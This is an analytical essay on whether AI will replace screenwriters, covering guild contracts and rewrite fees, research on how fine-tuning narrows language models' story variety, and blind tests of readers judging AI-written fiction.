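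A studio spending $50 million on a film saves almost nothing by risking a poor script, while a company that makes cheap serials may save a large part of its costs. The argument therefore implies that machines will take over the cheapest writing first. Early users of Screenburn, a new AI script tool, fit that pattern. The tool had attracted about 600 writers and five microdrama studios by December 2026, according to Myers (2026), in *AI-AI-GO!*. Its founders hope that a major studio will adopt it for developing stories.

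Myers, a screenwriter for 40 years, is unimpressed. He points out that 600 is tiny compared with the 21,000 members of the two writers' guilds, and that microdramas follow formulas, with a cliffhanger every two minutes. Screenburn asks the writer a series of questions and lays out a story from the answers, and he remembers a program called Dramatica doing something similar in the mid-1990s. He doesn't doubt that executives would love to replace writers, but he thinks audiences would notice.

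Audiences are less certain to notice than Myers suggests. Bergmoser, who writes for a living, read a screenplay by a friend who was an actor, not a writer. He finished it in one sitting and was impressed, and only afterwards learned that AI had redrafted it. This is one reader's experience of a script that a person had started, so it doesn't show that AI can write a good one from scratch.

Zhang Chiyu, a screenwriter on the Chinese film *The Lychee Road*, told Wei that the troublesome scripts are those that look fine, with a structure that works and dialogue that flows, but are still missing something. Affleck would recognise the complaint, but a producer who only needs a script that looks fine would be satisfied with these.

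People who sell or finance AI have made broader forecasts. In 2023, Greg Brockman of OpenAI imagined viewers using AI to rewrite the ending of *Game of Thrones* and perhaps put themselves in it. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying, "That is what entertainment will look like." The actor Ashton Kutcher expected in 2024 to generate his own films instead of watching other people's, though Fortune (2024) noted that his venture firm had raised $243 million to invest in AI companies, including OpenAI. Both ideas resemble the custom *Succession* episode that Affleck predicted that year.

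Microsoft's AI chief expects AI to automate all white-collar jobs in 18 months, according to a Fortune headline displayed beside Roytburg (2025), *OpenAI and Disney just ended the ‘war’ between AI and Hollywood*. Headlines about Affleck dropped his hedges, so this one may have left some out too. Brookings' *Five Hollywood writers discuss AI’s impact on their careers* (2024) gives writers and authors an "exposure" score of 100 per cent. Exposure means that AI could affect the work, not that it will do all of it, so the score fits Affleck's forecast of a useful tool as well as it fits replacement.

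Some people in the AI business are more cautious. An entrepreneur quoted in Longreads (2025) said of a film written by AI alone, "You could watch it", but "you're not going to like watching it". The head of the video company Luma AI called his product "iPhone to cinema" but added that it was "not full cinema yet" (Widescreen Review, 2025). Both men expected improvement, though "yet" doesn't specify when.

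Film-makers are already trying to sell whole AI films. Guy Danella of the independent company XYZ Films said a team had pitched him a 90-minute one and asked for a couple of million dollars, according to Malay Mail (2025). Wei reports that a Chinese animated feature about panda siblings, made with AI at every stage, was due out in 2026. Such films will test Affleck's prediction that AI won't make films from scratch.

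The best moral argument for this future is that more people could make films. An Australian director, who spoke to Bergmoser anonymously for fear of a backlash, said that a few people get to make a big-budget film while hundreds of thousands never will. He has a pile of scripts that were too expensive to shoot. Affleck also says that cheaper production would let new people in, but he expects them to need actors and a crew, which this director may not need.

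### How a bad draft can still hurt writers

The second group of critics starts from the studios' interests. In 2023 the screenwriter Jonterri Gadson said that AI obviously can't do what writers do, but said of the studios, "I don't know that they believe that, necessarily". Fortune (2023) reported that Gadson did not want writers to become "gig workers, just revising what AI does". No Film School's *Christopher McQuarrie Says the Future Belongs to the Writer-Producer* describes the danger as "cheap imitations" and quick rewrites, not a machine that writes Oscar winners.

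A screenwriter's newsletter, *The LLM in the room*, describes how this could happen. A development producer types an idea into ChatGPT and gets a script. The studio then hires an experienced writer to make it ready for production, for a small fee and the screen credit. The draft is so poor that the writer has to start again, and does all the work of an original script for "maybe 20%" of the usual fee.

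Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for an original script, which takes a writer 20 weeks, and $40,000 for a rewrite. These figures are invented, and the machine draft costs little enough to ignore.

| What the studio orders | Fee | Writer's time | Pay per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| An original script | $100,000 | 20 weeks | $5,000 |
| A rewrite of a useful machine draft | $40,000 | 8 weeks | $5,000 |
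| A rewrite of a useless machine draft | $40,000 | 20 weeks | $2,000 |

The studio saves $60,000 whether or not the draft is useful. If the draft is useful, the writer keeps the same weekly rate but loses 12 weeks of work. If it is useless, the writer does the whole job for 40 per cent of the full fee. If the writer got the newsletter's 20 per cent instead, the weekly rate for that job would fall to $1,000.

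The argument therefore holds even if Affleck is completely right about quality. A worse draft leaves the writer worse off, because it means more unpaid work. Audiences don't protect the writer either, because a person wrote the script that reaches the screen, so viewers have no AI script to reject.

A studio could always buy a bad first draft from a person, but that writer would want a fee and a share of the credit, and the union would back the claim. The studio would owe a machine neither, so a bad machine draft could be a better bargain.

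The argument has limits. The threat is greatest when work is scarce, because writers with better offers will refuse the job. A writer paid $40,000 might also stop after eight weeks and hand in a mediocre script. The studio would regret the saving if it wanted another *Good Will Hunting*, but perhaps not if it only needed something to release.

The WGA West's magazine, Written By, reported after the guild's meetings with every major studio that it had seen no evidence of them generating scripts with AI or assigning writers to work on AI material. John August, a member of the guild's negotiating committee, said before the 2026 talks that the studios "are not trying to replace us with AI", according to The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*. John Rogers, who co-chairs the guild's AI committee, still warned in Written By that if writers lower their guard,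 the studios will "take every opportunity to underpay us".

### Junior work and training data

Writers also fear losing the jobs in which people learn the trade. *The LLM in the room* predicts that a small group of established writers will take the rewriting work while the jobs below them disappear. Zhang argues that a writer's most important skill is now judgment, the ability to tell whether a character acts naturally or only because the plot needs it. If he is right, the industry still has to train writers in that judgment, which most acquire by writing a lot of bad material. A studio that uses AI to write all its first drafts saves money now but may have no writers able to fix them in ten years.

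Some writers now work training AI. The screenwriter Fowler (2026), in *I Work in Hollywood. Everyone Who Used to Make TV Is Now*, calls this work "the new waiting tables". She took 20 AI-training contracts from five platforms in eight months and found them soul-crushing. Her account shows that writers need the money, but not how much AI contributed to the shortage of writing jobs, which has several possible causes.

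Guild leaders say AI companies built their models from writers' scripts without asking or paying, a complaint that doesn't depend on whether writers lose jobs. When Disney agreed in December 2025 to license characters to Sora, the guild's governing bodies said in WGAE's *WGA on Disney-Sora Licensing Deal* (2025) that the deal appeared to sanction "theft of our work" by a company that had built its business "off our backs". Disney withdrew from the deal in March 2026 after OpenAI announced that it was closing the Sora app.

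The guild calls training AI on writers' scripts theft, but the courts are still deciding whether it is. August's argument is easier to defend, because he accepts that the studios own the copyright in the scripts. Writers already receive a share when a studio reuses their work, and he wants the same when a studio licenses it to an AI company. That claim would hold even if the tool worked perfectly and nobody lost a job. Affleck seems to recognize its strength, since he says he filmed InterPositive's dataset to avoid training on other people's work.

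"Keeping AI out" covers several positions. Billy Ray has "zero interest" in letting a machine write for him, according to RightsTech's *Hollywood's being reshaped by generative AI. What does that mean for screenwriters?* (2025). Myers asks why a script program should include AI at all. August wants payment, which is a demand about the terms of AI's use. Rushfield (2026) reported in *First Look* that the producer Kathleen Kennedy brought together actors, Oscar winners, studio executives and people from Silicon Valley to write a public framework for AI under human control. Affleck could probably support that framework.

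Writers who use AI themselves complicate the union's position. Dara Resnik, who has run two series, says she doesn't let AI write for her, but she had Claude work out a treatment for the medical problem in a bioterrorism thriller. She thinks writers who abstain will lose out to people above them who don't, and would "rather eat than be eaten". The critic Nina Metz replied in Nina Watches Everything's *A screenwriter defends their use of AI* (2026) that solving a fictional problem is writing. She asked how much a show's creator should earn if AI did part of the job, and whether studios would start to want a rebate. That question is also awkward for Affleck, who approves of writers asking AI how to delay a letter by two days in a story. Few people would cut a writer's fee for that, but Resnik's example is closer to the point where they might.

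### Can the guilds manage it?

Affleck told Rogan that "the guilds are going to manage this". He was talking about AI in general, but the remark is also his best reply to the rewrite argument. The studio saves the $60,000 only if it can call the job a rewrite, which the WGA's contract already forbids. A studio that gives a writer an AI screenplay must treat that person as the first writer, according to WGAW's *Artificial Intelligence*. In the invented example, the fee would return to $100,000 and the studio would save nothing.

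This reply also concedes that the poor quality of AI writing is not enough to protect writers, since otherwise the guilds would have nothing to manage. Affleck's reassurance rests partly on the strength of the writers' union, which can change faster than a writer's talent or the way a language model writes.

The guild won its AI rules through a 148-day strike by more than 11,000 writers, according to QMUL's *AI and Screenwriting*. It was in a weaker position three years later. Marc Guggenheim, who created several superhero series, told The Ankler that the WGA's leverage had always been the threat of a strike, "and we obviously didn't have that this year". In The Ankler's *The WGA Had Three Years to Think About AI. They Didn’t*, Rushfield accused the guild of putting off the hard questions about AI in 2023 and again in 2026. The harshest criticism comes from the far left, where World Socialist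 Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026) argues that the unions surrendered because they act for management.

The last charge goes too far, because the 2026 contract kept the protections from 2023, and August had said they were holding up. Guggenheim's point is more serious. A rule against cheap rewrites needs a union that can enforce it and renew it every few years, and a shortage of work makes both harder. The contract also covers only the companies that have signed it, so it doesn't help writers in China or those working for microdrama companies that never signed.

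### What would change each side's mind

The three positions overlap enough that no single finding would settle the debate. An excellent AI screenplay would refute Affleck's forecast, but the guild could still demand payment for training. A collapse in writers' fees would confirm the guild's fears without showing that AI can write. The table lists what each side would have to concede if the evidence on a question went against it.

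| Question | Affleck | People who expect replacement | People who want AI kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of AI writing | If AI writes something meaningful, his main forecast is wrong | If AI scripts stay below even a cheap producer's standard, people keep most of the work | If AI scripts are good, the case for human writers has to rest on fairness |
| Audience taste | If people choose to watch films that someone typed into existence, "never" was wrong | If viewers avoid AI films, being able to make them is not enough | If viewers don't care who wrote a film, public disapproval won't protect writers |
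| Synthetic actors | If a character like Tilly Norwood carries a popular film, he was wrong to dismiss the idea | If audiences want real performers, one person at a computer can't replace a cast | If synthetic actors take no work from people and copy nobody, some uses are harmless |
| Legal protection | If existing law and contracts fail, he was too relaxed about both | If they hold, studios can't use everything the technology makes possible | If they hold, writers can work alongside AI without losing their fees |
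| Jobs | If productions use AI to employ fewer people, the savings he praises come from wages | If employment holds up, "good enough and cheap" is a weaker argument than it looks | If junior jobs and fees survive, the ladder is safer than they feared |
| Pace of progress | If the models keep improving quickly, his complaints apply mainly to the ones he tried | If progress stalls, the one-person Hollywood film stays out of reach | If progress is fast, studios may skip the human rewrite, and a rule about rewrite fees will protect fewer people |

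## Whether AI writing tends to the average

Affleck's claim that AI writing goes to the average "by its nature" would, if true, apply to future models as well as today's. Most researchers who have measured how much language models' output varies find what he noticed, that the models repeat themselves and resemble one another. But most of this sameness comes from steps taken after a model learns from text, and developers could change those steps.

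### What a model learns from text

A language model learns by guessing the next word fragment in existing text, many billions of times. After each guess, the training software computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. It then adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

Suppose that stories with a certain opening continue with plot idea A half the time, idea B 30 per cent of the time and idea C 20 per cent of the time. A model that gave A a probability of 1 would receive an infinite penalty whenever a story continued with B or C. A model gets the lowest possible average penalty, about 1.03, by giving the three ideas probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model with the lowest penalty therefore predicts each idea as often as it appears in the text, including the rare ones. It does not compute an average, and plots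 hardly have one, since no plot lies halfway between one in which the detective solves the murder and one in which the detective committed it.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) turned this into a theorem in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For the three plot ideas that chance is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so two people who ask for a story get the same idea 38 per cent of the time. They prove that the chance of a match for a model differs from the chance for its training text by at most the square root of the model's excess penalty, which is its average penalty minus the lowest possible average. A model that guesses almost as well as possible must therefore be almost as varied as the text.

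Real models never predict that accurately, so their output can have too little variety or too much. Skobelev and colleagues trained thousands of small models on two artificial languages whose probabilities they knew exactly. Some of the models were too repetitive and others were too varied.

### Cautious sampling

After a model assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment, other software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how likely it is to pick a less probable fragment. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the software squares them before rescaling, which favours whatever was already likely. The table shows how squaring and cubing change the probabilities of the three plot ideas.

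| Setting | Idea A | Idea B | Idea C | Chance that two users get the same idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 (as learned) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| Temperature 0.5 (squared) | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 50% |
| Temperature 0.33 (cubed) | 78.1% | 16.9% | 5.0% | 64% |

Even this moves the output towards the most common option, which statisticians call the mode, rather than towards an average. At a temperature close to zero, every user would get idea A. Squaring the probabilities also makes the model's guesses worse, with an average penalty of about 1.09 instead of 1.03, so training on text alone would push the probabilities back to where they were.

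The example is simplified, because real software applies the temperature to each word fragment, not to a whole plot, so a higher temperature can produce odd wording around the same old story. If low temperatures were the only problem, anyone with access to the setting could easily fix it. Most of the experiments described below ran at temperature 1 or at the model's default and still found a great deal of repetition.

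### Preference tuning

A model that has only learned from text will continue a document, but it won't reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example answers. Preference tuning comes next. People compare answers, a reward score is fitted to their choices, and the developer adjusts the model towards answers that score highly. To stop the model from drifting too far, the developer also penalises departures from the original probabilities, with a strength called β. The best solution to this problem has a simple form:

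tuned probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose that raters like familiar text, so that among equally good answers the reward is α times the logarithm of the original probability. The exponential then becomes the original probability raised to the power α/β, and the whole expression becomes the original probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. That power is above 1 if raters prefer familiar text at all. If α equals β, the power is 2, and preference tuning has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. If β is half as large as α, the power is 3, and the chance of a match rises to 64 per cent. Unlike a temperature setting, this change is inside the model, so a user can't undo it by choosing another setting.

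Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) derived this result in *Verbalized Sampling* and tested whether raters favour the familiar. They used 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters still tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which untuned model supplied the probabilities. These ratings concern the helpfulness of an assistant's answers, and people may want more surprise from a story. If they reward originality strongly enough, the reward would favour less predictable writing.

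Mode collapse is the narrowing of a model's output to a few typical answers when many good ones exist. To find out when it happens, Zhang and colleagues had versions of one model, Tulu 3, from successive stages of training continue poems. They scored variety as 100 per cent minus the average similarity between continuations. The version trained only on text scored 45.4 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, lowered the score to 20.8 per cent, and preference tuning then lowered it to 10.8 per cent. The larger loss of variety therefore came from supervised fine-tuning.

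The example answers seem to matter a lot. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developer publishes the training data and every intermediate stage. Across 13 models and 15 tasks, the same tuning method led to different amounts of variety depending on the data used in earlier training.

The most detailed evidence about fiction comes from the same model family. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off 3,023 *New Yorker* short stories at four points and had versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model from four stages of training continue them. They compared the results with what the human writers had written next.

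| Who wrote the continuation | Variety of style across stories (people = 1) | Conflict | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* authors | 1.00 | about 20% | about 29% |
| Model trained only on text | 6.03 | about 47% | about 13% |
| Model after all tuning | 0.52 | about 7.5% | about 45% |

The untuned model was about six times as varied in style as the professional authors, so it did not tend to the average by nature. It was also far more melodramatic. The fully tuned model was about half as varied as the authors, and much calmer.

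One measurement by Li and colleagues does slightly favour Affleck. Human writers linger on a subject and then jump to another, and the study measured how uneven those jumps were. The jumps in the untuned model's stories were 8 per cent more even than those in the human stories, and tuning raised the gap to 22 per cent. So a little of the flatness may come from learning on text, or from this model's imperfect learning, but most of it came from tuning.

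### How alike the stories are

In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers who used AI-generated ideas produced stories that readers judged more creative but that resembled one another more. In *Echoes in AI* (2025), Xu, Jojic and colleagues set out to measure that resemblance in the stories' plots.

Xu and colleagues' best illustration uses a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 continue the story 100 times at temperature 1. In 50 continuations the policeman told him to take the second left, in 18 the second right, and in 16 he mentioned a bakery. None resembled Kafka's ending. Any one of these continuations would look competent, and a reader would notice the repetition only after seeing several.

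They then developed a score for how unusual each part of a plot is. The software cuts a story off at various points, has a model continue it many times, and counts how often the same plot development appears. A development that recurs even when the model has seen only the opening gets an especially low score. They applied the method to 100 stories from Reddit and summaries of television episodes. GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 repeated the same combinations of plot elements and rarely produced the ones that people had written.

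Newer models also repeat themselves. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, collecting 50 answers to each request from each model. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and computed how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one from OpenAI used some of the same phrases to advertise a line of iPhone cases.

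Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argued that a similarity score of 0.8 is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is close to 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20 and 32 per cent of answer pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so there is some real convergence, but less than the raw scores suggest.

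They also repeated the study's best-known test, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 750 answers, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and the models may have been repeating it about as often as people do. Neither team had reliable human answers to check this against. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdsourced answers to three prompts, but they suspected that AI had written most of them and did not use them as a baseline.

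Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by models with stories by people. They took 44 writing prompts from Reddit, each with two short stories that different users had posted within 15 minutes of each other. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then wrote two stories for each prompt. For 100 sets of three stories, human judges decided which of two stories had a narrative more similar to the third. Automated methods did the same for tens of thousands of sets, and the best of these methods agreed with the human judges 82 per cent of the time.

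When a person wrote the first story, another person's story beat a model's only 30.8 per cent of the time. When a model wrote the first story, a second story by the same model usually won 80 to 90 per cent of the time. In the automated judge's results, the effect was strongest among the leading commercial models. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude, in almost the same words Affleck used, that those models converge on a "mean" narrative.

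Geometry explains why that conclusion fits the numbers. If human stories scatter at random around a central point, the squared distance between two of them is, on average, twice the squared distance from either one to the centre. A story near the centre is therefore closer to most human stories than they are to one another. This is the best evidence that the finished products generate something like an average.

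The comparison is slightly biased against the models, because it sets two human stories by different authors against two stories by the same model. A single novelist would also repeat favourite situations. But stories by models from different companies were still much closer to one another than to stories by people, and competing novelists would not be expected to share the same habits.

### Elias the lighthouse keeper

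When a prompt gives almost no detail, the story a model writes most often is not an average one. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by giving five plain requests, such as "Write a story", to four small current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Half of the stories contained a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character named Elias. At least one of 11 words, including "clockmaker" and the names Mara and Elara, appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories.

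The name Elias appears about 2,428 times per million words in the AI stories, compared with about 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. It is also rare in the web text that Olmo 3 was trained on. Sharpening the original probabilities would have favoured common names and settings, so a tendency toward the familiar cannot fully explain why Elias appears so often.

Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source in Olmo's tuning data, which contains 78,958 stories. Only 3,053, or about 4 per cent, include any of the 11 words. The share was 3 per cent in the supervised stage, 8 per cent in preference tuning and 10.9 per cent in the final stage of reinforcement learning. Many of the other stories were fan fiction or contained adult material. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that tuning steers models away from copyrighted characters and sex, leaving the harmless lighthouse stories,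 but they have not tested this.

AI models also repeat plots in languages other than English. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) had popular Chinese models continue novels, five times each, and found very similar plots, often with a hero who sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs.

### What widens the range

The easiest remedy is to ask for several answers at once. Zhang and colleagues have the user ask for, say, five stories and the probability of each. They argue that this draws out something closer to the spread of stories the model learned from text, whereas a request for one story produces the typical one. In their tests on poems, stories and jokes, measured variety rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. With Tulu 3, the method kept about two thirds of the untuned model's variety in poems, compared with less than a quarter for an ordinary request.

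A model asked to begin a story with "Without a goodbye" wrote three stories about a man whose partner, Elara, has vanished from their bed. With the new prompt, it wrote about a friend's farewell email, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses at the turntables. Human raters saw a smaller improvement than these examples suggest. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), their ratings of pairs of stories rose from 2.74 to 3.06.

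Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for as many answers as possible, using simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities, and a version that also asked for probabilities covered 87.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also found that a plain list of jokes did nearly as well as one with probabilities. For stories, the plain list hardly helped, so asking for probabilities may be worth keeping there.

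Rewording a request also helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to answer as a poet who avoids clichés, or to think of the metaphor most models would choose and then pick another. Among answers whose idea they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent. But the number of different ideas showed no statistically significant rise, and many more answers were impossible to classify.

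Thennal D K and Hatzel were less successful. They showed each model all the earlier stories for a prompt and asked for one as different as possible, but the models' stories still resembled one another far more than they resembled people's. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 had little effect on models that had been through preference tuning. These results are consistent with the gains from the other prompts, because a model can double the variety of its stories and still produce much less variety than a crowd of people, and new wording or a new setting may leave the narrative structure unchanged. *Intent Factored Generation* proposes addressing this last problem by choosing the idea at a high temperature and then writing it out at a lower one.

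People can also restore the variety themselves. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories down a chain in which each contributor planned, wrote, reviewed or revised. They recruited 333 people and collected 427 versions of stories. They scored variety from 0 to 1, based on how much stories from the same prompt differed. All-human chains scored 0.53, and all-AI chains scored 0.19. The researchers then gave a person one job in an otherwise automated chain.

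| The person's job | Variety of the final stories |
|---|---|
| None (all AI) | 0.19 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

The paper's text lists the last figure under "Human Review", but its other results show that the figure belongs to revision. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, at a temperature of 0.5, the same setting that narrowed the three plot ideas above. They also ran a control at temperature 1.

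The roles in the experiment resemble jobs in film. A studio executive who only gives notes on an AI script would add almost no variety, since the AI mostly ignored the notes. A screenwriter who supplies the plan would nearly double the variety, even if AI wrote every line. A writer who rewrites an AI draft, the job that many screenwriters fear, would add the most. Human revisers in the experiment often cut or changed parts of the plot, while the AI mainly reworded the existing text.

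Developers can address the cause by changing the tuning, the step at which a mild preference for the familiar turns into a strong one. According to *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026), one existing method favours variety among good answers, and another allows ties between equally good answers in the raters' data instead of requiring a winner. *PRISM* (2026) describes other methods that reward rare results.

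Further training on a chosen body of text can also bring a model's variety closer to that of human writing, at least outside fiction. Skobelev and colleagues trained four tuned models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, three of the four repeated themselves between 1.6 and 2.9 times as often as the respondents did. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models began too repetitive and others too varied, and both moved towards the human level.

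By the same reasoning, a model trained on one screenwriter's work should move towards that writer's range. This would get rid of Elias and replace the chatbot's house style with the writer's. It would not give the model the variety of a whole industry, because no single writer has that. One writer's scripts are also a small amount of text, and Skobelev and colleagues found that the improvement depends on having enough text.

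### Two complaints in one

Affleck's description fits the chatbots he tried, but he is wrong that AI writing tends to the average "by its nature". Training on text teaches a model the range of human writing, and the untuned Olmo model can produce writing wilder than anything in *The New Yorker*. The sameness depends mainly on how developers tune the model afterward. His forecast therefore doesn't follow from the way language models work unless he also assumes that developers will keep tuning them in much the same way.

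AI companies might keep tuning their models to write predictably, because most users want reliable answers and companies have little reason to make their products less predictable for screenwriters. The lack of variety has persisted through several generations of models, and Thennal D K and Hatzel think greater scale has made it worse. But a company that wanted to sell a model for fiction could tune it differently, and the experiments suggest that this would produce more varied writing.

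Affleck's sentence also combines two complaints that need separate evidence, that AI stories resemble one another and that each one is bad. A machine that produced the script of *Good Will Hunting* every time would have no variety, but the script would still be excellent. In the chain experiment by Li, Hu and colleagues, readers rated the all-AI stories as more creative than the all-human ones, though the AI stories were much more alike. Measuring how similar stories are therefore cannot show whether AI writes well, which depends on how readers judge each story individually.

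The two complaints overlap in places. Kafka's ending works because hardly anyone would expect it, and a system that favours expected endings will tend to miss endings like it. The calm that Li, Zhu and colleagues found in fiction from tuned models also appears within each continuation, which has fewer conflicts and moves more evenly from one subject to the next. A drama with little conflict has a problem even if no other drama resembles it. But Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether they minded the calm, and did not test screenplays.

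A producer who needs one good script can order a hundred AI drafts and keep the best, but this helps much less if fifty of them repeat the same detail, such as a policeman saying "second left". Rival studios using similar models would also be choosing from similar drafts. Each might be satisfied with its own film about a lighthouse keeper, but audiences would discover that other studios had made one too.

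## How readers and viewers judge AI-written stories

Affleck doubted that AI would write anything "meaningful", but he didn't define the word. A story can be meaningful because it moves the reader, because it offers something new, or because it draws on its author's life. Researchers can test the first two by asking readers what they think of a text. They can't test the third that way, because readers can't tell from the text alone whether it draws on its author's life.

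Damon associated meaningful writing with lived experience. Rude Vulture's *Ben Affleck side eyes people who use AI for Companionship* quotes him saying that Dwayne Johnson's hospital scene "comes out of a lived human experience". By that definition, a language model can never write anything meaningful, because it has not lived a human life. No experiment could prove Damon wrong, but his definition doesn't settle whether a studio could fill cinemas with an AI-written script.

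*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) cites a body of research showing that people guess at an author's intentions as they read. In one earlier experiment it describes, researchers attributed identical metaphors either to a famous twentieth-century poet or to a computer program. Readers found the "poet's" metaphors more meaningful and came up with richer interpretations of them. The paper contrasts this research with the common argument that readers respond to the page and not to the author's biography, best known from Roland Barthes's essay "The Death of the Author".

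That result only partly supports Damon. Readers' beliefs about the author changed what they got from the text, but the researchers could change those beliefs by changing the name. A viewer who wrongly thinks a scene comes from the writer's childhood may be just as moved as one who is right. Experiments therefore need to measure separately how people judge AI writing when they don't know who wrote it and how much their judgment shifts when they think they do.

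### Blind comparisons

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran the most detailed blind test, reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They hired 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes and paid them $75 a passage, with no time limit. Each passage could be up to 450 words long and had to imitate one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Marilynne Robinson. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions as the writers, which contained 20 samples of the author's prose, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen.

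For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also trained GPT-4o further on that author's complete works. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe the events in each one, and trained the model to turn the description back into the passage. They excluded from the training the passages that the writers and models would later imitate.

Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style. The readers were 516 college-educated general readers and the 28 writers, who served as experts but never judged their own work. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage.

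| Readers and question | AI with instructions only | AI trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| Experts, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

The study mostly reports odds ratios, which make the gaps look larger. If a share *p* of choices goes to the AI passage, the odds ratio is (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))², so 27 per cent corresponds to 0.13 and 58 per cent to 1.87. The shares in the middle column of the table were calculated from the odds ratios using this formula.

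The experts shared Affleck's low opinion of what a chatbot writes on request, but the general readers slightly preferred the AI's writing even before the extra training. The general readers also hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement on the quality of the chatbots' passages was 0.08, against 0.41 for the experts, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. Their 57 per cent is therefore an average of very different tastes, though the same could be true of a cinema audience.

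In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), general readers said they liked passages that flowed and were easy to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for long sentences. Experts paid more attention to the narrator's voice and to precise observations about a character's motives. The extra training seems to have removed many of the clichés that experts disliked, which fits the evidence that much of the chatbot style comes from how developers tune their models.

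Chakrabarty and Dhillon then told 21 of the writers when they had preferred an AI's passage to a colleague's. One was "pretty horrified", and several lost confidence in their own taste. Many began to value writing for the process and intention behind it instead of the quality of the result. They had moved to Damon's sense of "meaningful" after finding that the AI's writing could satisfy them in the first sense.

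The experiment tested how well a passage was written much more than whether the writer could invent its content. In one pair, a narrator alone in the woods imagines a statue of a woman surrounded by lost children. An expert preferred the AI version for its rhythm, but the situation came from Robinson, whose prose the model had trained on. The study is good evidence that AI can write a passage readers admire, but much weaker evidence that it can write an original one. The models also date from 2024, so the experts' 27 per cent is a poor guide to how they would judge today's chatbots.

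Newer evidence comes from a *New York Times* quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson, which FlowingData (2026) described in March. More than 86,000 readers took part and 54 per cent preferred the AI passages, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. But the newspaper had Claude pick each piece of human writing and then write its own version. The blogger mleddy, who chose the human passage three times out of five, objected in *AI or Humans?* (2026) that some of the human samples weren't especially good. A human editor might have picked stronger ones, so the eight-point lead doesn't show that Claude writes better than people.

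The chain experiment by Li and colleagues, in which readers rated all-AI stories as more creative than all-human ones, avoided that problem because people wrote their stories for the study. The researchers logged typing and attempts to paste text to check that people wrote the human contributions themselves. They told the raters that any story might be by a person or an AI, but not which. The result is relevant to Affleck's forecast because the raters were judging creativity, not just polish.

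### From a passage to a screenplay

A two-hour film's screenplay runs to roughly 20,000 words, so a 450-word passage is about 2 per cent of one. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a passage of that length is enough to show the voice and quality a writer must keep up in a longer work. They accept that the models they tested could not keep a plot consistent over thousands of words, but expect that models eventually will. FlowingData expected longer pieces to favour human writers "for now".

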